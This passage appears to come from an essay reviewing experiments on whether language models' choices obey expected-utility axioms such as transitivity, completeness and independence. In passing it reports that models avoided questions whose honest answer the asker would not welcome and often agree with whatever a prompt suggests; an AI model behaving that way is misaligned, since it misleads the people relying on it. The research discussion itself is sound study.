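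In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten companies pairs of tasks and had each model begin the one it picked, so that its choice had some consequence. The models preferred short versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. Several also strongly favoured an option because of its position. After a statistical correction for this, the more capable models had stronger preferences, and they also produced fewer cycles. However, Wang and colleagues report that another 2026 study of revealed preferences, by Yamin and co-authors, found only moderate coherence.

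### Which axioms the trend supports

The evidence that models converge on the axioms is strongest for transitivity. More capable models have fewer cycles, both in the preferences they state and in their choices among tasks they must then do. The money pump for circular preferences is also the simplest, so a defender of the forecast would expect models to satisfy transitivity first. But a model can learn a consistent ranking from consistent text, and nobody has shown that any model learned one from the losses that cycles cause.

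The evidence on completeness is harder to interpret. Tak and colleagues let models answer "Indifferent" and counted a violation if a model called two options incomparable or changed its choice when the order of the options was reversed. But a model with a preferential gap could answer "Indifferent" every time and pass the test.

Evidence that language models satisfy independence is mixed. Reasoning models comply more often, and those that consistently maximize average payoffs comply automatically. The fearful version of Qwen and the small Gemma model do not fit the expected utility formula. Even a model that chose A and D in Allais's problem might not be violating independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who in 1986 explained Allais's choices by giving up completeness instead. To decide between the two explanations, experimenters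 would need to test the same model for gaps in its preferences.

The evidence that language models converge on expected utility is weakest for Ellsberg's problem. Reasoning brings models closer to it when the odds are known, but Qwen, a small model, avoided unknown odds even with reasoning switched on. Larger models may behave differently.

These tests also don't show whether a model would stand by its choices after seeing that they conflict with an axiom, which is the question Savage and Ellsberg cared about most. An experimenter could point out a conflict between a model's choices and an axiom it has endorsed, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people, and let it revise either one. Models often agree with whatever the prompt suggests, so the experimenter would also have to give some of them an equally confident argument for Allais's side.
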